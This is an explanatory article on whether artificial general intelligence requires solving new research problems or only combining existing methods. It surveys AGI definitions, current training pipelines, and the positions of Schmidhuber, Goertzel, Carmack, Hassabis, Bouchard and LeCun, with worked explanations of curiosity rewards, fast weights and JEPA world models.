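# Does artificial general intelligence need new research problems solved, or only existing methods combined?

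## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches a capable human across essentially all cognitive tasks, from reading and arithmetic to planning a project and learning an unfamiliar job. In the 1990s, a small group of researchers on the margins of their field used the term to describe their goal. Today some of the largest technology companies say they are close to AGI or have already reached it.

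Researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence still needs. Some think its parts already exist in published work, much of it decades old, and only need to be combined and run on enough hardware. Others point to specific problems that nobody knows how to solve. Still others suspect that nobody has yet described the most important obstacles.

### How the definition changes the answer

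One well-known definition comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). This definition is based on output, so how a system does the work and what it lacks make no difference as long as it does the work better than a person.

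A second kind of definition starts from the human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They borrow a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results, divide it into ten domains such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each domain a tenth of the score. AGI is 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57% in 2025, with nothing at all for storing new long-term memories. (That model is no longer near the front: thezvi, in *AI #197*, a newsletter of December 2026, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.)

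An AI system might keep no lasting memory of its work but read a file of notes every morning. If the notes are good enough for it to outperform human accountants, its poor memory is no obstacle under OpenAI's definition, and nobody needs to solve the problem of machine memory to meet that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tests to detect such workarounds. On their scale, the system falls short of AGI because it lacks lasting memory, however well it does the accounts.

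The psychological definition is stricter in some respects and looser in others. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialist know-how, and describe their target as human-level rather than "economy-level" AI. A system could therefore score 100% and be unable to fit a boiler or run a clinical trial. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, the definition also omits autonomy and leaves it unclear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires autonomy. Which problems must be solved to reach AGI therefore depends on the definition used.

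Forecasts vary widely with the milestone a survey asks about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

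Public claims about AGI seldom include a definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the field has no generally accepted test. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026) without repeating the economic definition. AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), while by others present systems still lack essential abilities.

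A dispute between Elon Musk and Yann LeCun in November 2026 was also less about the mathematics that prompted it than about which abilities count as superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reported late that month that the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, though the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised it. Musk took the result to show that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that machines still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports both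 remarks.

### How developers build a current system

Most leading systems begin as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The usual design is the transformer, introduced in 2017.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, and often images and sound. Given a passage of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program compares this prediction with what came next and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that take in billions or trillions of examples and last for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict the next word well, a network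 needs a good deal of knowledge about the world that the words describe.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often assign the score by checking the final answer or running the code. Developers have used this stage to train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

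Finally, developers surround the model with software called a harness (many engineers say "scaffolding"), which supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model produces a command, such as to search the web or run a program, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished.

A harness can greatly change the result. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. Anyone listing what AI systems lack therefore has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with everything around it.

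Developers can train a model further, but its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Many lists of what is still missing for AGI therefore include continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills from experience after deployment without losing earlier ones.

### Four states of a missing piece

Suppose AGI requires a particular capability. Researchers may know how to supply it, know only partly how, or not know at all. It helps to divide these possibilities into four cases.

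The method may already exist and work at scale. For example, to interpret a word in a long document, a system must find the earlier words that affect its meaning. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, does this by computing how relevant each part of the input is to every other part. Most of today's leading models use it.

A method may also be published but untested at scale. LeCun has long argued for world models, learned models that predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than individual words or pixels. A robot running Meta's version followed commands to move objects it had never seen before, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer.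 So far, planning with world models works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Nobody has built a large enough version to find out whether the method would also work for running a business or a laboratory.

A third possibility is a named problem, an obstacle that researchers can state but have no adequate method for. One example is learning from little experience. The robotaxi company Waymo's driving systems have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while the Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. This comparison somewhat understates the human's experience. One reader answered LeCun that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and a learner driver can indeed already see, move and guess what pedestrians will do. Even with a generous allowance for that, the gap is large.

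The last case is the unidentified problem, an obstacle that nobody has stated. There can be no current example, because giving one would identify the problem, but a past example fits roughly. According to the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I*, some researchers said around the release of GPT-4 in 2023 that they felt something more was needed. Reasoning models and tool use followed. The example is imperfect because people had complained about language models' weak reasoning well before then, though many of them could not have said what form the remedy would take. The post quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who similarly said "it's hard to know what we need."

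Much of the argument about AGI is over whether a given capability needs new research or only existing methods. Someone who believes in JEPA may think the method for learning from little experience has already been published and only needs a proper test. A skeptic may read the same papers and consider the problem unsolved. Both can be well informed, because there is little evidence to settle the disagreement until the method is tested.

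Some people think the components of AGI already exist, where a component is a method that does one job within a larger system. On this view, every necessary capability has a published method behind it, even if nobody has tried that method at scale. The remaining work is to make the components work together, run them at sufficient size and repair what breaks. Others think named problems remain, meaning that at least one necessary capability has no adequate method and researchers can say which. A third group thinks the decisive problems are unidentified. They believe that fully solving every problem on today's lists of open problems would still leave a system short of AGI, for reasons that would become clear only afterwards.

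A fourth view is that AI systems will themselves discover whatever methods are missing. This view is compatible with any of the other three, but it makes each of them matter less in practice, because a long list of unsolved problems is less of an obstacle if machines can work through it quickly. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe the worry that present systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them, in which case people would still have to supply the missing ideas.

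### Why this is not the question of scaling

Scaling means raising capability by adding computation, data or model size while keeping the method largely the same. Sarma and colleagues say that arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is about the limits of scaling, that is, whether existing deep-learning architectures will reach AGI with more computing power and data or whether fundamentally new approaches are necessary. In this framing, anyone who doubts that scaling will be enough seems committed to the view that new approaches are needed.

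An intermediate position is that no language model, however large, will amount to AGI, but that every missing part has already been published. Researchers who hold this view expect recombination, which means building a more capable system by joining and adjusting published methods, without a new principle. LeCun comes close to this position. He has said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, yet his proposed alternative joins world models to reinforcement learning, and Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed one of the central algorithms of reinforcement learning in the 1980s. Whether his world models are finished components or still a research problem is open to dispute, so he is hard to classify.

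People who say that scaling will suffice tend to mean more than making models larger, and a good part of what they call scaling is already combining existing methods. As Sarma and colleagues describe this position, it includes tool use, document retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and incremental improvements to the architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

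The two questions also call for different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would test whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle genuinely new tasks. If they could not, the case for scaling alone would be much weaker. But the failure would not show whether the solution was an existing method, perhaps from a neglected 1995 paper, or an idea nobody has had yet.

### What depends on the answer

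The answer affects, among other things, how research money should be spent. If the components already exist, the sensible investments are hardware and the work of combining those components into one system. If named problems remain, specialist teams should work on them, and bigger data centres may do little to help. If the decisive problems are unidentified, there is a case for spreading funds over many unfashionable approaches, since nobody can tell in advance which will reveal what is missing. Companies hedge between these possibilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described his laboratory's effort as half scaling and half innovation.

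Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on the answer. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who believe present architectures suffice typically expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, those who believe a few targeted inventions are necessary expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who believe deep learning faces fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Individuals depart from this pattern. Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 but still lists unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Someone who expects machines to do the research can believe both that a great deal is missing and that AGI will arrive soon.

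A forecaster can extend a trend in computing power or test scores for as long as the method behind it keeps working. For a named problem, the record of similar problems gives some guide to how long a solution might take. Forecasters have no such record for a problem nobody has identified. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. His new figure necessarily included some judgement about unidentified problems, but readers cannot tell from a single percentage how much that judgement affected it.

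## The view that the components already exist

The argument that AGI needs only recombination has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A general agent needs a limited set of faculties, such as perception, memory, prediction, planning and curiosity, and somebody has published a method for each.
2. Many of these methods disappointed at first because computers were too slow to run them at a useful size.
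3. Computers are now fast enough.
4. What remains is therefore to combine the methods.

The conclusion also rests on the seldom-stated assumption that combining the methods requires no new principle. Few researchers defend the whole argument. Those who come closest tend to emphasize one part of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion as stated.

### Schmidhuber and the Munich reports

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design used for speech recognition and translation on phones for much of the 2010s. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2019), which he was still revising in 2026, traces many of the basic ideas of present AI to about twelve months at the Technical University of Munich in 1990 and 1991. He told the magazine The Nomad that his group had also produced "pretty much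 all the current buzzwords" in those years.

Schmidhuber attributes the long delay to the price of computing. In 田's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), an interview for the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, he says that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and that this is why his group's techniques from the 1990s now run on billions of phones. At that rate, computing would become ten million times cheaper over the 35 years from 1991 to 2026.

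Four of the Munich ideas are directly relevant to AGI. The oldest is the recurrent world model. A recurrent network has feedback connections, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. In 1990 Schmidhuber used one to predict what an agent would sense next, including pain and reward signals, while a separate recurrent network, the controller, chose the agent's actions.

An agent that has no task yet also needs some reward for exploring, which Schmidhuber called artificial curiosity. In his 1990 version, the controller's reward was the world model's prediction error. Training therefore pushed the model toward accurate predictions and the controller toward situations that the model predicted badly. This goes wrong when the agent meets pure noise. A television showing static is never predictable, so the agent could collect rewards in front of it forever. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward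 to the model's improvement:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

If the model's error on the static is 0.9 both before and after training, the reward is zero. If its error about what lies behind an unopened door falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the reward is 0.5. Once the room is familiar, the error stops falling and the reward there falls to zero too.

For longer tasks, Schmidhuber proposed subgoal learning. An evaluator network learns to estimate the cost C(a, b) of getting from situation a to situation b. Given a start s and a goal g, a second network proposes an intermediate situation z, and is trained to minimize the total cost C(s, z) + C(z, g). Because the evaluator is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change in z would change the total cost and use this to improve z in steps.

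Fast weight programmers, from March 1991, provide short-term memory. In an ordinary network only the activity of the units changes from moment to moment. Schmidhuber had one network learn to rewrite the weights of another while it ran. A network with H units has on the order of H² connections, so this leaves far more room for temporary information. In one version, the slow network turns each input into a key k and a value v and adds their product to the fast weights W:

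W ← W + v kᵀ

To look something up, the system forms a query q and computes

W q = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

The result is a sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. Attention in a transformer works in nearly the same way, and Schmidhuber now calls his version the unnormalised linear transformer. Unlike the standard transformer, it doesn't rescale the matches to add up to one. It also needs less computation for long inputs, because a hundred times more input takes only a hundred times more computation, compared with ten thousand times more for the standard transformer.

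The controller, the world model and the curiosity reward would work together roughly as follows in a robot that has just arrived in an unfamiliar building.

1. The controller chooses an action, more or less at random at first, and the world model predicts what the robot's sensors will report.
2. The robot acts, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual readings.
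3. The controller receives a reward equal to the model's improvement, so it becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to something learnable.
4. After many rounds the model is accurate enough to stand in for the building. When someone asks for a parcel, the controller tries out sequences of actions in the model and keeps the one with the best predicted result.
5. The robot carries out the plan, and anything unexpected on the way becomes new training data for the model.

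Subgoal learning would divide a long errand into stages, and fast weights would let the robot remember where it put the parcel that morning. Combining these two methods with the controller, the model and curiosity is an extrapolation, because Schmidhuber described those three together in one technical report but subgoals and fast weights in separate ones.

He does not conclude in his retrospective that AGI needs only recombination, and he has little faith in simply enlarging today's systems. Scaling present language models "has little to do with AGI", he told 田, because a baby learns through experiments that it invents for itself, without downloading the web. He also thinks that the field gave up something useful when it moved from recurrent networks to transformers. His example is parity, the question of whether a string such as 01100 contains an odd or even number of ones. According to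 Schmidhuber, transformers fail to generalise on it and simple recurrent networks learn it quickly. (A language model with a suitable harness can get round this by running a three-line program.)

In 2022 LeCun described planning at several levels of abstraction as an open problem. Schmidhuber replies that his 1990 subgoal system solves it "at least in principle". Both can be right, because the system's plans are only as good as its estimates of what it takes to get from one state to another. Nobody has an evaluator that can make such an estimate for a goal like turning an empty office into a profitable company.

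In 2014 Schmidhuber also co-founded a company to build AGI for the physical world using neural world models. He says it reached remarkable milestones but may have been ahead of its time because real robots are so challenging. By his own rule, computing was by then tens of thousands of times cheaper than in 1990. This suggests that slow computers were not the only thing holding back the 1990 design, although he could answer that 2014 was still too early.

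### Goertzel's cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, comes closer to the conclusion that existing methods only need to be combined. In 2018 he said that AGI does not need radically new algorithms. He thinks it does need cognitive synergy, his term for several learning methods helping one another when they get stuck.

Most methods of reasoning and learning search through possibilities, which multiply explosively as the problem gets larger. Goertzel would give a system several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and past episodes, each with a method suited to it. Suppose a household robot has to open an unfamiliar jar. A logical reasoner could derive a plan from facts about lids and friction, but the number of possible chains of inference is enormous. The memory for episodes can narrow the search by retrieving how the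 robot opened a similar bottle, so that the reasoner needs to examine only plans like that one. If that fails, a trial-and-error method can test a few grips, and the results become new facts for the reasoner.

For this to work, the methods need a shared representation of knowledge, and each needs a way to detect when it is stuck. So Goertzel can hold that the algorithms are old and still expect combining them to take years of research. His view is hard to test before the system is complete. A half-built system may do badly because a method it depends on is missing, in which case its failure is weak evidence against the design. His OpenCog project set out to build a system that combines methods in this way.

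### Carmack's short program

John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video games Doom and Quake, left Meta in December 2022 to work full-time on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. He had prepared by asking Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, for a reading list. Sutskever gave him about 40 papers and told him they covered 90% of what mattered.

In a 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack said that some work from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s may be worth reviving. Many ideas from that time, he said, failed only for lack of scale, because their inventors were using one-megahertz computers. He was testing several of these ideas and trying to combine separate fields that he thought held pieces of the AGI algorithm. He said the tools of deep learning will almost certainly get researchers the rest of the way to AGI.

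He also expects the finished program to be short, "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. The Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he puts the brain's share at about 40 megabytes, loosely coded. He argues that human intelligence must therefore begin from fairly compact instructions, with experience supplying the rest. He also notes that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 is only thousands of lines long.

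The argument makes a short program plausible, but a short program can still be very hard to find. The fast-weight update fits on one line, but 26 years passed between Schmidhuber's report and the transformer. The genome is also not evidence that the necessary lines have already been published.

Carmack himself thought that about half a dozen insights were still missing, and he wanted to find them before spending $100 million on hardware. He said that researchers do not yet have the "final synthesis" of supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and he did not know how perceiving the world and acting in it come together. He said that AGI, unlike his earlier work on games and rockets, was "not a simple matter of engineering". In 2023 he expected suitable hardware to be reasonably common within a decade, so he did not think the premise about computing was quite true yet. He nevertheless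 gave a 60% chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 and 95% by 2050. His confidence seems to come from the small number of missing insights and the simplicity of recent ones, many of which he found easy to follow once he had studied them.

### The case for joining specialists

The three views so far rest on history, engineering judgement and biology. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to show mathematically that a system of connected specialists will beat a single large model. The paper calls such a system "agentic AI" and defines it as several agents, each with its own strengths, and a mechanism that divides tasks and passes them to the right agent. It cites coding assistants such as Codex and Claude Code as early examples.

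The paper begins with a drawback of generality. Training a single model means finding one setting of its weights that minimises its average error over all tasks. For example, a model might have one adjustable weight and two equally important tasks, one done best when the weight is 0 and the other when it is 2. If both tasks are equally sensitive to the weight, training settles on 1, which suits neither. The paper calls this the average trap. But a real network has billions of weights and may be able to use different ones for different tasks, so how much performance suffers depends on how often tasks conflict.

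Next comes the amount of data. Suppose the inputs have D dimensions in total, while each of K specialised tasks varies in only d. With N training examples, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

single model: N^(−1/D)

routed specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

Halving the single model's error takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much if D is 20. Halving the specialists' error takes only 16 times as much if d is 4.

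The size of this advantage depends largely on the assumptions. Liao and colleagues give each specialist a map from the full input to the few dimensions that matter for its task, while their single model has to learn over the whole space. But they also describe the data as lying on low-dimensional surfaces, and a large network may be able to discover and exploit that structure too. In the main derivation, they also assume that the router makes few costly mistakes and that the tasks overlap little. They discuss routing errors separately, and expect the best number of agents to lie between too few, which gives each too broad a job, and too many, which makes the right one hard to choose. They support their case with a derivation, and report no experiment of their own showing that such a system beats the best single model.

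They acknowledge that existing systems of many agents often fail, and blame poor arrangement of the agents. Errors can accumulate when work passes through a chain. If ten independent agents each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. To limit this, they want agents that judge or vote at the points where a mistake would do most damage. They list three pressing open problems: finding good arrangements automatically, building routers that cope with growing numbers of agents, and designing tests that trace a failure to its source. They think the specialist agents are largely available, but that combining them still requires research.

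### Present methods and their claimed ancestors

In June 2026 Schmidhuber published another retrospective, with a preface by David Ha, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI. Ha wrote that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months of 1991. In the newsletter essay *Five Months in Munich*, produced with some help from AI, akmaier (2026) accepts much of this account of their origins but lists what later researchers added.

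The table draws on both accounts and includes some terms not yet defined. Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Residual connections carry a signal past a layer unchanged, which keeps very deep networks trainable. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detector across a whole image.

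| Present method | Claimed ancestor | What the ancestor lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the transformer (2017) | Fast weight programmer (1991) | Normalised matching, several attention mechanisms in parallel, a reliable training recipe and a form suited to modern chips |
| Pre-training of language models | Stack of recurrent networks, each passing upward only what it failed to predict (1991) | Computing power and very large collections of text |
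| Distillation, as in DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | A network trained to imitate that stack (1991) | Scale, data pipelines and later forms of reinforcement learning |
| Residual networks (2015) | Hochreiter's thesis (1991), then LSTM | A version for networks without feedback, which arrived with Highway Networks in May 2015 |
| GANs (2014) | Adversarial curiosity (1990) | A formulation and demonstrations that others could readily reproduce, and graphics processors |
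| Convolutional networks that won image contests (2011–12) | Convolutional networks developed in Japan (1979–88) | Mainly fast graphics processors |
| World models for robots | Recurrent world model and controller (1990) | Computing power and capable robot hardware |

Image recognition fits the argument best. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group set a record for reading handwritten digits by training plain deep networks on graphics processors. It used backpropagation, a way of calculating weight changes that Seppo Linnainmaa had published in 1970. A year later the group did the same with convolutional networks and more than halved the error rate in an object-recognition contest. Both results came mostly from running old methods faster. The transformer supports the argument less well, because its designers also made several choices that the 1991 report did not contain.

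### Whether anyone could have picked them in advance

To turn an idea from an old report into a working method, somebody has to find a version that trains reliably on real data at a price others can pay. According to akmaier, thousands of researchers did this work over 25 years.

Schmidhuber answers that researchers in 1991 could not have afforded to run a convincing demonstration, and that some of the methods did work at the time on small problems. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) describes a 1993 experiment in which a network had to connect events 1,200 steps apart. In 2021, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber also showed that the fast-weight update, one of the early methods, is formally the same computation as linear attention, a modern one. These answers establish that the core of some present methods existed early, but not that a 1991 researcher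 with a modern data centre could have skipped the later design work.

The dispute over where these methods came from is also a dispute over credit. Schmidhuber (2022) wrote an annotated history of deep learning to correct accounts he considers misleading. He accuses LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, of republishing other people's methods without acknowledgement, and says they should lose the award. The disagreement over GANs is partly technical, because Schmidhuber insists that a related method he published in 1991 was a pure contest between two networks, contrary to what Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their 2014 paper. He holds that inventors deserve credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it.

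How the later researchers found their methods matters to whether AGI needs new research, though who deserves the credit does not. If they took the methods from the old reports, the archive was a useful source of components, but if they rediscovered them, the published solutions saved them little work. Rediscovery does happen. Schmidhuber says that in 1987 he published what he believed was the first paper on genetic programming, the automatic evolution of computer programs, and learned only later that Nichael Cramer had published one in 1985.

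Hindsight is a harder problem for the argument, because the table includes only early ideas that led to successful methods. The same Munich group also proposed the Neural Heat Exchanger, a training method modelled on the physical device, which never became a standard way to train networks. Nothing in the reports of 1990 and 1991 showed which ideas would succeed.

Pre-training shows how hard it can be, even for an expert, to choose the right components. By Schmidhuber's account, his group introduced it for deep recurrent networks in 1991 and soon found that LSTM made it unnecessary. Other researchers revived it for networks without feedback in 2006, and in 2010 his group showed that those networks didn't need it either. Someone choosing components for AGI in 2010 would have had good reason to leave out pre-training, which is now the first stage in building most leading models.

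Carmack would reply that nobody has to choose correctly the first time. He described himself as a random test point, deliberately searching in different places from the large laboratories, whose researchers he thought had similar backgrounds and were working in the same direction. Cheap computing makes many such tests possible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate methods can form more than a million subsets, even before anyone decides how to connect them, so the search needs some guide to which are promising.

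Schmidhuber can fairly claim to have chosen world models in advance, because he has backed them since 1990, long before the current companies that build them. According to akmaier, his 2026 essay again names world models, artificial curiosity, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and self-improving systems as the route he expects to lead to AGI. If a system built mainly from those parts reaches AGI, it will be hard to dismiss his prediction as hindsight.

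## The view that named problems remain unsolved

Some researchers list memory, learning on the job, and planning at several levels of detail among the things AI still lacks. Schmidhuber says he solved the planning problem in principle in 1990. The researchers who make these lists disagree widely about how many obstacles there are and how long each will take to overcome.

### Hassabis's list and his dates

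Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview recorded at Davos in January, that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them in continual learning, memory, long-term reasoning and planning, and the context window, which is the amount of material a model can take in at once. Making the window larger helps, but he would prefer a model that stores only what matters, as he says the brain does.

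His standard for AGI is higher than most. The system must have every cognitive ability that humans have shown, so it would have to be able to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also requires physical skill at the level of an elite athlete. In January he thought AGI in this sense was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036.

Over the next nine months, the middle of his range moved five years closer. On 18 February, at a summit in New Delhi, he said AGI was five to eight years away, Observer (2026) reported. In April he told the start-up investor Y Combinator "2030 or something like this", according to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*. About a month later he told an audience at Stanford "2030 plus or minus a year", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) contrasted with the January forecast in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.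 By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

His list of missing abilities changed much less. In April he still called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory unsolved, and said AGI would probably require all of them. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with autonomous agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. After a Google event in May, he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements call for some caution. In January 2025 he had said AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030, so his estimate moved later during 2025 before moving back towards those dates in October.

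Yarrow Bouchard, who writes online about AI forecasting, argued around the end of 2025 that Hassabis's list of unsolved problems is inconsistent with the dates. The problems are decades old. Researchers were already publishing papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, one approach to planning at several levels, in the early 1990s. Bouchard thinks most of the new money pays for scaling, with very little left for research on these problems. Hassabis also does not seem sure that his list is complete. Bouchard could not see what would justify expecting a solution to every item within a few years.

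But the age of a problem is weak evidence about how much longer it will last. Biologists had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for about 50 years when DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved the problem in 2020. Hassabis led DeepMind, and the experience probably affected his expectations.

He also seems to think part of the solution already exists. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, and he describes this line of work as continual learning in a narrow domain. He wants to know whether his researchers can "blend" it with large general-purpose models, which he is sure will be a key component of AGI. He says nobody has yet worked out how to change the model itself as it gains experience. The AI Corner (2026) quotes him in April as expecting "one or 2 things missing on top of what we already know works". If the blend succeeds, the breakthrough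 he is waiting for may be a combination of existing methods.

### Bouchard's six problems

Bouchard had published a longer list in November 2025, arguing that AGI requires fundamental research on six problems and that large language models had made no progress on any of them.

- Hierarchical planning means dividing a task into tasks that contain further tasks. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat unless it suddenly gets up.
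- Continual learning would end the division between training and use.
- Learning from video is difficult because a single pixel, unlike a word, has no meaning of its own.
- Data efficiency means learning from a handful of examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began with 971,000 recorded human games, or more than 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes each. By Bouchard's account it then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.
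- Generalization means coping with things that the training data barely covered, such as a cartoon banana after a thousand photographs of real ones.
- Reliability means being right so often that nobody has to check. For driving, that could mean 99.999% of the time.

Bouchard considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and refuses to guess beyond that, because 30 years and 120 years both seem possible. Bouchard relies on the physicist David Deutsch's argument that a trend gives no reason to expect more of the same unless someone can explain its cause. For the same reason, Bouchard rejects the pessimistic forecast that each of these six problems needs centuries, which assumes that slow progress will continue. But this leaves little support for the claim that AGI is very unlikely within a decade, except an impression of how hard the problems are, which Bouchard admits is a vague intuition.

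The chance of solving all six problems depends on whether they are separate. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being solved by 2035. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all six by then is only about 12%. If one method solved all six, the chance would be 70%. The problems may overlap, since a system that learned well from its own experience might also need less data and make fewer mistakes. Hassabis's phrase "one or two" suggests that he thinks a few advances would solve several of the problems at once.

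The claim of no progress is also too strong for at least some of the listed problems. Language models improved enormously on one narrow test of generalization, the ARC puzzles described below. Reliability is a matter of degree, and a system can become useful for more jobs without becoming perfectly reliable. Bouchard cites Ilya Sutskever, who in 2023 named reliability as the most likely reason that language models might disappoint economically, though he said in the same interview that he did not expect them to.

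### Predicting video without predicting pixels

LeCun has the most developed remedy for the third problem on Bouchard's list. He would like machines to learn about the world in much the way a child learns, by watching, that unsupported objects fall. Predicting the next word is manageable because a language model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of around 100,000 entries or more. Video has no such vocabulary, and even a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits.

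A network cannot list them all. The simplest alternative is to have it produce one predicted frame and to train it to reduce the squared difference from the real one. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a fork and is equally likely to go left, giving frame y₁, or right, giving y₂. The expected error of a prediction p is

½(p − y₁)² + ½(p − y₂)²

and the value that minimises it is p = (y₁ + y₂)/2. This is a picture of two half-transparent cyclists, one on each path, which is the one outcome that will certainly not happen. A few seconds further ahead there are many more possible futures, and their average is a blur. The network also wastes effort on details such as the flicker of every leaf, which nobody could predict and which make no difference to where the cyclist goes.

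LeCun's JEPA design moves the prediction into an abstract space. An encoder E turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and a predictor P estimates the list for the next frame y from the list for the present frame x and an action a:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

If the encoder omits the leaves, they cannot cause an error. The fork is still a problem, because the average of two summaries may not describe anything real either. LeCun's 2022 proposal therefore gives the predictor an extra input that selects one of the possible futures. The encoder can also give the same output for every frame, which makes the predictor always right even though it has learned nothing. Designers prevent this with added training rules, such as one that forces the outputs to vary between frames.

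Today's video generators weaken part of this case. They avoid the blur by sampling one possible future at random, and the results are often sharp and plausible. LeCun's argument is stronger where a machine has to plan. A robot comparing a thousand possible actions doesn't need a detailed video of each one, and accurate object positions matter more for its task than realistic leaves.

Most of the parts of LeCun's remedy are old, and to that extent it recombines existing methods. He and colleagues at Bell Labs used a pair of identical encoders to compare signatures in 1993, and engineers have controlled chemical plants since the 1970s by trying out actions in a model before taking them. But LeCun also wants the system to learn its own levels of abstraction, from muscle movements up to a travel plan, and his proposal for doing this has not been convincingly demonstrated.

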